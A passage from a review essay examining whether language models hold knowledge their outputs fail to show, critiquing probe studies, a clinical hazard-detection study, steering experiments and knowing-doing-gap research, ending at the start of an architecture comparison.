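These cases limit what repeated sampling can achieve. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy to 23.7%, from 21.2% for the model's single most straightforward answer. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. A working system could not achieve that extra gain, because it would have to generate the correct answer itself.

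Another possible explanation is that the probe merely learned to prefer standard names. Its correct training examples exactly matched the name in Wikidata, while its wrong ones were random samples drawn at a setting that makes unusual answers more likely. This preference would have helped at test time, because the added answer was again Wikidata's own name for the thing. The probe could not have reached 9% by generally preferring likely answers, since the added answers were very unlikely. Testing the probe on the candidates without the question would show how much the form of the names contributes.

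Many probe studies compare answers to different questions, so a probe can succeed by detecting which questions are easy. The design rules out this more common problem because K compares only answers to the same question, and the training examples also came in pairs that shared a question.

### The choice of output to compare with

A probe can be more accurate than a model's output because the output is measured poorly. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed the average difference between hidden states for correct and wrong answers to fifty questions, then scored new answers by how far their hidden states lay in that direction. On a set of school science questions with four options, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 46% to 59%. On TruthfulQA, whose wrong options include popular misconceptions, accuracy rose from 29% to 80%.

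The lower figures come from a method that measures the probability the model assigns to the text of each option, adjusted for length. The prompt neither lists the options together nor asks which one is correct. A common misconception can score well because people often repeat it. A stronger comparison would list the options and read the model's probabilities for the letters A to D.

The fifty labelled questions also give the probe an advantage, because they show which answers are scored as correct on a particular test. In three smaller models, a direction learned from the science questions improved TruthfulQA scores by 5 to 13 points, while one learned from TruthfulQA itself improved them by 38 to 45. Most of the gain depended on examples from the same test. Armstrong and colleagues take this to mean that models represent factual correctness and the avoidance of misconceptions separately.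 It could equally mean that the probe learned from the examples what TruthfulQA's correct answers look like.

The direction also failed to help when a model wrote its own answers. Using it to choose among five generated answers to trivia questions gave 35.3% accuracy, slightly below the 36.0% of the model's ordinary answers. Choosing a correct answer whenever one was among the five would have given 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the failure to a change in the format of the answers.

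### A cut-off in the wrong place

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) make the most detailed case that much hidden knowledge is already present in the output. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, the premises of an argument and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did. The other half differed from a valid conclusion by one edit, such as swapping "module" and "application" in a sentence about software. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

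A probe on the model's hidden states did far better, with an AUROC (the chance that the probe ranks a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one) of 96.4%. The arguments followed 30 logical structures, and Villuri and colleagues always tested the probe on a structure they had left out of its training.

They then looked at the last step before the answer. The model computes a score for each possible token, and the difference

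m = score of YES − score of NO

decides which of the two is more probable. This margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 88.7% of the time, with no probe and no training. The model had most of the information in its output, but m was above zero for every conclusion, so the answer was always YES. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations too high.

Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.6 and an invalid one a margin of 2.2. With the usual cut-off at zero, the model outputs YES for both. With a cut-off at 2.93, the average fitted value, it gets both right. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy to 81.0%, again on structures left out of the fitting. Answering YES for the half of the conclusions with the highest margins worked just as well.

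The larger models in the same family need less help:

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when only YES or NO is possible | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 88.7% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| AUROC of the probe | 96.4% | 98.9% | 98.9% |

The 8-billion-parameter model seems worse than the 4-billion one in free answers, but 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. A large part of the gap between its free answers and the probe's results came from this failure to follow the format.

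Four worked examples in the prompt raised the smallest model's accuracy to 81.4%. They moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and left the ranking of the conclusions largely unchanged, so they acted mostly like a new cut-off. Thinking raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, which is higher than any cut-off could achieve with the original margins. This suggests that the model worked out something it had not computed before.

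The position of the cut-off also explains much of the effect of wording. Across 90 combinations of models, phrasings and answer labels, accuracy fell steadily as the margins moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. But when the models had to answer with arbitrary letters, such as "B" for a valid conclusion, the larger ones sometimes swapped the letters for valid and invalid. The 4-billion-weight model then had an AUROC of 3%, which means it ranked invalid conclusions above valid ones almost every time, and moving the cut-off cannot correct that.

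#### Removing clues from the candidates

A probe might flag an invalid conclusion because it sounds odd rather than because it doesn't follow from the premises. To test this, Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on the conclusions alone. This control reached an AUROC of 81.7%, compared with 96.2% for a matched probe that also had the premises, so much of the signal had nothing to do with logic. The premises mattered most when the wrong conclusion used the same words in different roles. In those cases, the control reached 59.2% and the probe with the premises reached 91.5%.

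A spatial task removed such clues entirely. The model reads a list of moves by an ant on a grid and must say whether the ant ends at a given position. Every wrong position is the true endpoint of some other path, so the position alone gives no clue to the answer, and the candidate-only control scored exactly 50%. On paths of four to six moves, the margin reached 53.8% and the probe 58.1%. The small model had apparently failed to track the ant on these paths, so there was little knowledge to find. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 58.7% and the probe 70.4%.

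That last difference, almost 12 points, is larger than any in the logic task. It weakens the conclusion that the output contains nearly everything the probe can find. A small model that has partly solved a problem may have information in its middle layers that does not reach the margin.

Villuri and colleagues use the comparison to predict which repair will work. If the margin ranks the cases well but the answers are poor, changing the cut-off should help. If only the probe ranks them well, the repair requires access to hidden states. If neither does, a linear probe has found nothing for either repair to recover.

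#### What the cut-off does not explain

A misplaced cut-off cannot account for the results of *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the scores, and moving a cut-off does not change the order. When Gekhman and colleagues had the model judge an answer, they scored it by the relative probability of the tokens for "correct" and "incorrect", the same kind of quantity as the margin, and the probe still did better.

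The two studies test different tasks. A model that checks an argument has everything it needs in the prompt, while a model that names a record label must retrieve the name from its weights. The output may lose more information when the model has to retrieve the answer. The probe may also have had an unfair advantage, since it was trained on 2,000 labelled questions and the external methods were trained on none. Training a small classifier on the model's output probabilities with the same labels would help separate the two explanations.

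### Clues in the question and the answer

A probe can also use other clues in the text. Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions, and compared probes with ten simple features of the visible answer, such as its length and whether it was complete. For the 4-billion-weight model, the simple features predicted correctness on new structures with an AUROC of 94.7%, compared with 81.8% for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, so these wrong answers were recognizable from the text alone. Marking answers by keywords added to the problem, because the marks then depended partly on the same features.

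Features of the question can also predict whether the answer will be wrong. A model knows little about events after its training data end, so it is likely to answer incorrectly when a question mentions a recent year. A probe that detects the year will then seem to detect ignorance. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) addressed this by adding questions about obscure older facts, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards. It also compared each probe with classifiers given only features of the question, such as its words, subject and expected difficulty.

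With Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points better than the best of these classifiers, which is within the noise, and it did 2.5 points worse on the obscure facts. But with Llama 3.2 3B, the probe was ahead by 21 to 25 points on two other sets of factual questions. When Kazei trained it on one set and tested it on another, it kept about four fifths of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. A larger Qwen model did not show the same advantage, so model size does not explain the difference. Probes that rely mostly on information about the question in one model family may therefore use information about the model itself in another.

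Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested how much a probe of a model's hidden states helps detect errors in answers about computer security, beyond what can be observed from outside the model. They trained one classifier on the question, the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers, and a second on the same information plus the probe's score. When the models had to write the code for a known weakness or attack technique, adding the probe's score improved AUROC by only 0.2 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. On multiple-choice questions, it improved AUROC by 2.9 and 6.0 points. Llama's gain on these questions fell to 3.9 points when the first classifier also used the full text of the response.

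The tiny gain on the written codes is weak evidence about the hidden states. Qwen repeated certain invented codes, so the identity of the code alone predicted its errors with an AUROC of 98%, which left hardly any room for improvement. The multiple-choice results are better evidence, and there the hidden states did improve prediction somewhat.

Another control is to probe a different model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of other models that had read the same question. On standard tests, the model's own hidden states gave no advantage. They suggest this is because different models tend to get the same questions right. Testing the probes on questions where the models disagree would show whether they detect information specific to one model.

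Even a probe with a real advantage may detect something other than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge. When a wrong answer draws on what the model knows about the subject, its hidden states look much like those of a correct answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe on a model's first answers and applied it unchanged when a user asked again. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose on 79 of 80 questions where the model repeated its wrong answer. It also rose when the model switched to the correct answer after the user supplied it, so the probe apparently followed whichever answer the model settled on. Four of the other models did not show this reliably on new questions, so the result is not general.

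Servedio et al. (2025) object that earlier studies often used artificial true and false statements, which may not resemble what a model writes.

Most of these results concern error detection, which is easier than knowing the answer. A probe may detect that "BMW" is probably wrong without containing any trace of the correct answer, Volvo Buses. Ranking the correct answer above many plausible alternatives, as Gekhman and colleagues required, is much better evidence that a model knows a fact.

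### The clinical study as a test case

*Interpretability without actionability* combines several of these problems. Its 53-point gap for Qwen 2.5 7B is the probe's AUROC of 98.2%, a ranking score, minus a detection rate of 45.1%. The detection rate means little by itself, since a system can detect every hazard by labeling every case dangerous.

The published figures allow a fairer comparison. Qwen caught 65 of the 144 hazards and raised a false alarm on 40 of the 256 benign cases, or 15.6%. Let s be the share of hazards that the probe would catch at the same rate of false alarms. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots hazards caught against false alarms. To the left of 15.6% this curve cannot rise above s, and to the right it cannot rise above 1. Therefore

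0.982 ≤ 0.156 × s + 0.844

and s must be at least about 0.88. Accuracy gives a similar picture. With its own cut-off, the probe classified 96.3% of the cases correctly, while the model's answers were right in 70.3%. The difference between the two measures is therefore a real flaw in the subtraction, but it does not explain the gap away.

The way the study scored the model's answers explains more of the gap. A program searched each response for phrases such as "call 911" and "call your doctor", so it missed advice in the third person, such as telling a care coordinator to contact the patient's doctor. With a refined list of phrases, the share of hazards counted as caught rose from 45.1% to 72.9%. Some hazards were also privacy concerns, which a good response might address without sending anyone to a doctor.

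The most serious problem is where the cases came from. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, but 188 of the 256 benign ones were real messages from patient encounters. A probe that could tell only the source of a case would have an AUROC of about 83%, counting ties as half, and the source is easy to detect from style. The probe on the first layer already reached 96.4%, using hidden states averaged over the whole message, which at that depth reflect little more than the words. Layer 23, the best one, added less than two points. Much of the probe's success may therefore come from vocabulary and style rather than medical judgment by the model.

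A fair test would use only the 200 cases that the physician wrote (132 hazardous, 68 benign). The model caught 47% of the hazards in this set and raised false alarms on 32% of the benign cases. Researchers would train and test the probe on these cases, set it to the same false-alarm rate, and compare it with a classifier that uses only the words. They would also ask the model for a plain YES or NO and measure the margin between the two answers. If the margin ranked the cases nearly as well as the probe, a new cut-off might correct many errors without changing the model's hidden states.

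### Attempts to correct the errors

The clinical study also tested ways to use information inside two models, Qwen and Steerling-8B, to correct their failures to detect hazards. Steerling-8B has a layer of 33,732 medical concepts that users can adjust. For Qwen, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a larger set of features, and held the features linked to hazards at chosen values. They also steered hidden states by pushing them in the direction that separates detected hazards from missed ones.

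| Model and intervention | Missed hazards fixed | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: hazard features fixed | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
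| Qwen: steering at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

In Steerling, changing the hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones. The hazard concepts were already almost inactive, so setting them to zero removed very little. Fixing features in Qwen changed no outcomes, even at double strength. The study suggests that later layers compensated for the change. The intervention may also have been too weak, since even a random push at another layer altered some answers.

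Strong steering had a modest net benefit that random directions did not match at strength 5. The study describes the work at layer 22 as activation patching and the work at layer 23 as a separate method, but both add the same kind of direction at neighbouring layers, so they are closer to one test than two. The researchers also tested the direction on the same hazards they derived it from. The counts include only hazards, so they do not show whether steering caused more false alarms among the benign cases. Steering that made the model recommend urgent care more often would fix some missed hazards even if it did not make the model better at telling hazards from benign cases.

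#### Whether failed correction counts against a probe

A failed correction is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. Editing a computation in the right place is much harder than reading from it, and an attempt can fail because it uses the wrong layer, direction or strength. The study's steering direction differed from the one that separates hazardous cases from benign ones (their cosine similarity was 0.50, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation), so the study never fed the probe's hazard classification back into the model.

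If an intervention fails to change the model's answers, that counts against the claim that the model's later layers use the information in the form the probe detects. The probe would probably be detecting a by-product if well-aimed changes to that information, strong enough to alter other behaviour, repeatedly left the relevant answers unchanged. The clinical interventions do not meet that standard.

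A successful steering result also needs a control. Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states in a direction linked to refusing, and most invented answers changed to start like refusals. Only about a third became complete refusals, and forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its hidden states, worked equally well. Pushing the opposite way turned refusals mostly into invented answers and left correct answers unchanged. The direction controlled whether the model attempted an answer but did not supply missing facts.

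### What a probe result needs to include

A probe can show that a model holds a fact only if it has to pick the correct answer over plausible wrong answers to the same question, and only if the test facts are absent from its training data. *Inside-Out* meets both conditions. The researchers should then retrain the probe without the question, to measure how much the candidate answers give away, and train another classifier on the visible text alone. Using hidden states from a different model that has read the same text is a stricter control, although the probe will succeed on both models if both know the fact.

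To show that a model holds more knowledge than it expresses, a study also needs the best available measure of what the output expresses. This measure should use the model's probabilities and its own judgment of each answer, with a fitted cut-off and as much labelled training data as the probe received. The study must score the probe and the output with the same metric on the same cases. The published studies each meet some of these conditions. *Inside-Out* lacks a trained measure of the output, and the strictest logic and spatial tests do not require the model to recall a fact.

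Even then, showing that the model could use the information requires an intervention, such as patching with the layers chosen in advance and a fair control. Behavioural evidence can partly show this with less effort. A model that names the Boardwalk after a few lines of thinking has at least produced the name itself, whereas a probe that picks the club from a list was given the name.

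## Whether failing to act on a stated rule is the same failure

A model can write a rule down correctly and break it a few lines later, which researchers call the knowing–doing gap. A model that states a rule has already recalled it, so whatever goes wrong must happen afterwards. Researchers still often treat the gap as part of the same pattern as failures to recall or combine facts.

A model that fails to act on a stated rule may not notice that the rule applies to the case. It may notice but be unable to carry the rule out, for example because the rule requires arithmetic that the model gets wrong. Or it may work out what the rule requires and still take a different action that its training made more likely. Only the failure to notice is close to a failure of recall, because in that case the model has the information but nothing in the prompt brings it out.

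### A rule that the model writes out and breaks

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested models on a multi-armed bandit, a game with several slot machines, each of which pays random amounts around its own fixed average. The player doesn't know the averages and has a limited number of plays, so trying a new machine means giving up a play on the best one found so far. In this version, the machines are coloured buttons and the player has 50 presses.

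The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule is a standard way to play. It gives each button the value

U = average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of presses so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed this button. The player then presses the button with the highest value. After ten presses, a game might look like this:

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus for uncertainty | U |
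|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 6 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| Blue | 4 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 1.57 |
| Yellow | 0 | – | infinite | infinite |

Red has the best average, but blue has a higher value because the player has tried it less. Yellow has the highest value, since the rule gives an untried button an infinite value.

The prompt told Gemma 2 27B to write down the UCB rule, calculate the value of every button and act on the result. Over 64 games, the model's calculations put the right button on top in 87% of steps. Yet when its calculations were correct, it pressed the best button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made what Schmied and colleagues call the greedy choice, the button with the highest value among those already tried, which in the example would be blue. (If these two figures are shares of all steps, as the study's own totals suggest, the best button's share of the correct calculations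 is 24%.)

Once a player has tried every button, the greedy choice and the best choice are the same, and the study counts such a press as best. All the greedy errors must therefore have come while at least one button was untried. The model failed at one particular step, pressing a button it had not tried, rather than at the rule in general. When the researchers made it try every button once at the start, it played almost as well as the UCB rule.

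The study's sample response also makes it less clear that the model knew what to do. The model gave the untried buttons an infinite value and wrote that it would explore them later, but then concluded that a button valued at 1.47 had the highest value and acted on that conclusion. The mistake was in the conclusion it drew from the values, so at least in this case the model did not identify the right action and then choose another.

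Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on the versions of Gemma 2 with two and nine billion weights. They had the models reason and play, and rewarded them for the points they won. Both models lost less reward afterwards, and with ten buttons, the share of buttons the smaller one tried rose by 12 percentage points. Giving it an extra point for each untried button it pressed raised that share from about 50% to 70%. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing–doing gap, but they compared calculations with actions only in the untrained 27-billion model. Their results therefore show that the trained models explore more, but not whether they act on their calculations more often. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the smallest model on the moves of a UCB player, without any of the calculations, and it played about as well as that player, so a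 model can evidently learn to follow a rule without stating it.

### Concepts that a model can define but not use

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, studied concepts instead of a single rule. Exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and a small set of questions can rule them all out. The researchers call such a set a keystone. A person who correctly judges whether each example in the keystone is valid will judge every other example correctly too. A model has potemkin understanding, named after the sham villages of Russian legend, if it judges the keystone examples correctly but gets others wrong.

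"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. The models had to define each concept, then judge whether examples fitted it, write examples of their own, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word did not rhyme.

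The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. For concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. The study reports a failure rate of 0.55 for judging examples, on a scale where guessing scores 1. Since a guess is right half the time, the models got about 27% of these questions wrong.

The prompts named the concept, so the models did not have to notice that it was relevant. More likely, they could not apply it. Finding a rhyme requires information about how words sound, which a definition of ABAB does not supply. Definitions are also common in training text, and a model may reproduce one as it would complete a familiar encyclopedia article. The comparison is therefore between an easy test of knowledge and a harder test of use, which was also a problem with WikiProfile. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understand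 the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they support this with examples and did not test people on the same tasks.

They also suggest that models hold conflicting versions of a concept. To test this, they had each model write an example and then judge it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 2%. Yet DeepSeek-R1 failed about as often as the other models on the main tasks. Its mistakes must mostly come from consistently misapplying concepts, so internal conflict cannot be the general explanation.

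### Problems that the prompt does not name

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested whether models can recognise which concept a problem calls for without being told, as employees must at work. It used 223 professional tasks and 16 models from 10 organisations. In one task, a buyer offers to acquire a company but sets a 48-hour deadline and demands exclusive talks. An expert would suspect that the buyer considers the company underpriced and wants to prevent rival bids. Models tended to calculate what the company was worth and take the terms at face value.

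Each task has about five core criteria, and a response that misses any of them scores zero. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, passed 27.9% of the tasks. This low figure partly reflects the strict scoring. A model with an independent 77.5% chance of meeting each of five criteria would meet all five only 28% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 could have met most of the criteria and still failed most tasks.

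According to Maloo, the models can explain the relevant ideas from game theory when asked, so their problem is applying them unprompted. Maloo proposes that the cause is a "cooperative default", in which models rarely treat the other party as an opponent because training rewards helpful, agreeable answers. In another task, a company pays developers for finding bugs and the number of bugs found rises by 316%. Every model praised the programme, and none pointed out that the developers who wrote the code were finding most of the bugs, which suggests that they were creating bugs to be paid for finding them.

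Explaining a concept is much easier than using it to analyse a negotiation, and some tasks also require specialist knowledge. In one task, the model must write a performance plan for an engineer who has sued a former employer. To pass, the plan must avoid goals that depend on colleagues, because the engineer could later blame those colleagues in court. A model may understand wrongful dismissal well but never have learned to avoid such goals. Maloo acknowledges that the study has no human baseline and did not repeat the tasks with hints. Without the hints, the results don't show whether a model failed to notice the problem or was unable to solve it.

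Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) did compare prompts with and without hints in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*. They collected more than 15,000 science questions that have no valid answer because they contain a false premise, a contradiction or a missing condition. They gave 1,000 of these to four models with three different prompts. In the first, they only asked for an answer. In the second, they also told the model to explain any problem that prevented an answer. In the third, they asked directly whether the question had a problem. The table shows how often the models identified the problem.

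| Model | No hint | Hint | Asked outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

In one question, there are 543 club cards, and Jake holds 561 of them and returns 111. GPT-4 subtracted, added and answered 93. When asked whether the question had a problem, it replied that Jake could not hold more cards than there were. The researchers read 646 such pairs of GPT-4 responses. In about 35%, the model went straight to the arithmetic, and in about 25% it answered the part of the question that made sense.

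All the test questions were flawed, so a model that found fault with everything would score 100% when asked outright. The last column therefore overstates what the models know by an unknown amount, and only a matching set of sound questions could correct it. Even with the hint that a problem was possible and that they could object, the models missed more than half of the flaws. Apparently, telling a model that it can object is not enough to make it check the question as carefully as it does when checking is the whole task.

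### Knowledge that helps once the model writes it down

In *The Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks*, Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025) tried to measure directly how many errors come from unused knowledge. They gave models pairs of American patents with very similar wording and asked whether both described the same invention. The correct answer was always no, because the patent office had approved each patent as new. Llama 3.1 8B answered yes for about 70% of the pairs.

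The researchers then had the model write six questions about each patent that would help it tell the two apart. They tested it on a sample of 5,000 pairs with the questions alone, with the questions and its own answers, and with the questions and answers based on scientific papers. If the model lacked the necessary knowledge, only the papers should help much. The questions alone helped a little, the model's own answers helped considerably, and the papers added a further, smaller improvement. Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the errors came from failing to use knowledge the model had.

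This resembles the recall experiments, in which a list of related facts helped Gemini 2.5 Flash name a king of Nepal. Basic questions seemed to work best. The model with 8 billion weights did better with questions written by itself or by a 1-billion-weight model than with questions from the 70- and 405-billion-weight models. The smallest model asked "what is" or "what are" in 68% of its questions, and the largest in 44%.

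But every correct answer was "no", so anything that made the model say "no" more often would look like better use of knowledge. In the study's own checks, Llama 3.1 8B usually also said yes when asked whether the patents were different. Much of its 70% error rate may therefore reflect a tendency to say yes, which a page of extra text could weaken without helping the model understand the patents. The improvement would be better evidence of unused knowledge if the model could still recognise two descriptions of the same invention.

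### How much the size depends on the task

The gap is far smaller in a study of cancer treatment. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine models released between June 2025 and April 2026 on 2,005 treatment decisions. In 3.1 to 9.1% of the items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it. For Gemma 2 in the bandit game, the corresponding figure is 66 to 69% of all presses. The models in the cancer study are also much newer, so the task may not account for the whole difference.

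Even the lower figures may be too high, because a program searched the reasoning for the correct step and would count a model that only listed the right treatment as one of three possibilities. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-Plus had the largest gap, at 9.1%, but it failed to give a fully correct answer to 68% of the items based on treatment guidelines, so knowledge it stated but did not act on can explain only about an eighth of those failures.

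The models failed most often on guideline items that required choosing the right course before considering any details. Of the items that required sending the patient to another part of the guideline, 77% were solved by none of the nine models, compared with 22% of those that required choosing between parallel options. Zhang, Li and colleagues see this as a weakness in judging which guideline pathway applies. But only 176 of the 567 guideline items that no model solved required this judgment.

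General caution could produce much of the same pattern. About 84% of the guideline items called for more information before acting, and a model that nearly always asks for more information will do poorly on the rest. Seven of the nine models decided to treat or redirect the patient in only 5 to 9% of items, although about 16% required it. GPT-5.5 was much more willing to act and did best at redirecting patients, but it also acted too early in 20.6% of the guideline items, compared with 4.2 to 7.7% for the cautious models. But caution doesn't explain everything, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the cautious models, redirected patients almost as well as GPT-5.5.

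### An experiment that separates the explanations

Giving a model progressively more help on the same task would show where it fails. The table sets out what each explanation predicts.

| Help added to the prompt | The model does not notice the rule | The model cannot carry it out | Training favours another action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name of the rule that applies | recovers | still fails | still fails |
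| The result of applying the rule | recovers | recovers | still fails |
| A reward or instruction that favours the right kind of action | still fails | still fails | recovers |

The experiment also needs similar cases where the rule does not apply. Otherwise a model that objects to every question, or distrusts every buyer, would seem to recover.

Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, comes closest to testing the second row. The paper uses a game in which a scorekeeper reports which of two options pays, but may at some point start reporting the opposite of every result. The prompt includes one verified result that shows whether the scorekeeper is lying. Two large Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 70B nearly always detected a lying scorekeeper. In a separate prompt, the models had to say which of two new options paid. If the scorekeeper is lying, the right choice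 is the option reported as losing.

In games where they had correctly identified the liar, the Qwen models made the right choice only 12 to 20% of the time and Llama 37 to 44%. Guessing would give 50%, so the models tended to follow reports they had judged false. When the prompt stated whether the scorekeeper was lying, they chose correctly about 99% of the time. So they could act on the verdict once it was in the text, and any preference for the reported winner did not stop them.

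This result has more in common with a two-hop question than with the bandit experiment, which is Nik Khah's comparison. The models had to reply with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning, and the second prompt did not contain their earlier verdict. They therefore had to work out again that the scorekeeper was lying and use this to choose an option in one pass. The verdict corresponds to the unnamed bridge entity, and the failure disappears when the verdict is included in the prompt.

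Gemma 2's mistakes in the bandit game have a different source, because the model had already written out the values. Researchers could give it the finished table of values and ask only which button to press. If it then pressed the untried button, its original mistake was in comparing the values. If it still pressed a familiar one, training had probably biased it towards actions that had already earned rewards. Replacing "infinite" with an ordinary large number would show whether the unusual value was the problem.

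### Which cases resemble a failure of recall

The patent errors look most like failed recall, because the model did better after writing down what it knew. This assumes that the improvement was not just a shift towards answering "no". The errors on the flawed science questions look only partly like failed recall. The models usually found the problem when asked to look for one, but the hint had only a weak effect, which suggests that a habit of answering also plays a role.

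The bandit errors are failures to act on knowledge rather than to recall it, because the rule and the values were in the model's context and it could use up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning at every step. The same is true of the oncology cases, in which a model names the right treatment and then asks for more information instead of committing to it.

More thinking did not consistently help models apply concepts or exercise professional judgment. In the study by Mancoridis and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained to think, was somewhat better than DeepSeek-V3 at judging examples, no better at writing them and clearly worse at editing them. On KWBench, GPT-5.4 passed 21.1% of the tasks at its standard setting and 12.8% at a setting that allows more thinking. These are only two comparisons, but they suggest that the models did not merely fail to retrieve the right concept. If they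 had, thinking should have helped here too, since it recovered many unrecalled facts in WikiProfile.

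## Whether the gap survives a change of architecture

Nearly all the models discussed so far are transformers that send each token through their layers once. If that design causes the gap, models built differently should have a smaller gap or none. The depth argument, that a fact can be stored in an earlier layer than the one where it is needed, implies this.

### Comparing families and comparing architectures

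Many results described as holding "across architectures", including those of Dai and colleagues, come from families of similar transformers, so they do not show what would happen in a state-space or looped model.

Another problem with comparing released models of different designs is that they also differ in size, data and training. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, compared 21 released models with 1.2 to 32 billion weights, only some of which shared a training set. They measured, among other things, how much the hidden states of different tokens varied at each layer. At the last layer, the transformers kept 87% of their peak variation on average and the state-space models 55%. But when the researchers replaced many of the trained weights with random ones, the order reversed, and the state-space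 models and hybrids ended with three to nine times as much variation as the transformers. The difference between the trained models therefore depended on what they had learned, not only on their design.

A controlled comparison trains every model from scratch on the same text and changes only the architecture. This takes a lot of compute, so most such comparisons use very small models.

### Sixty-four models trained on the same text

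The strongest controlled evidence comes from Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, for which Zeyuan Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion weights. Most trained on one trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text, and a few of the smallest trained on two trillion. Training one 8-billion-weight model cost about $100,000.

The runs cover four designs. Llama is a standard transformer. Mamba2 is a state-space model, and GLA5 and GDN2 are improved versions of two related designs, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet. Mamba2, GLA5 and GDN2 are all linear models, which means that their computing cost grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Instead of looking back at every token, they keep a memory of fixed size and update it as each token arrives. In gated linear attention, the memory is a matrix S, and the update is

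Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ Dₜ + vₜ kₜᵀ

where Dₜ makes old contents fade, kₜ is a key computed from the current token and vₜ is the value to store under it. Gated DeltaNet first checks what the memory already returns for the key and then writes only the correction.

Allen-Zhu trained each design with and without Canon layers, which give each token a direct connection to the three tokens before it. A transformer otherwise has to use attention even to move information from one word to the next. If hₜ is the hidden state of token t, a Canon layer replaces it with

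h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀⊙hₜ + w₁⊙hₜ₋₁ + w₂⊙hₜ₋₂ + w₃⊙hₜ₋₃

where w₀ to w₃ are learned lists of numbers and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Canon layers add less than 0.2% to a model's weights. Without them, GDN2 beat GLA5 on standard benchmarks at every size. With them, the two designs scored within 0.3 points of each other, so much of GDN2's advantage had probably come from mixing neighbouring tokens and not from its more elaborate memory. Even a controlled comparison can credit the wrong component.

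The linear models trained on identical batches of text in the same order and had memories of equal size. The comparison with Llama is slightly less controlled, because Llama trained in fewer, larger steps and, at the two smaller sizes, on shorter passages. Allen-Zhu tried two or three learning rates for each design and did not repeat runs with different random starting weights.

To test recall from the prompt, Allen-Zhu gave the models five sentences stating people's birth years and asked for one of the years. A two-hop version gave three people's birth years in sentences such as "Ann was born in 1987", and then linked three new people to those years, for example by stating that Bob and Ann shared a birth year. The models had to complete a sentence such as "Bob was born in the year of" without writing out any intermediate steps. In some versions, unrelated text from Wikipedia separated the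 sentences. The table gives the results for the models with eight billion weights.

| Test | Llama, with and without Canon | Linear models | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
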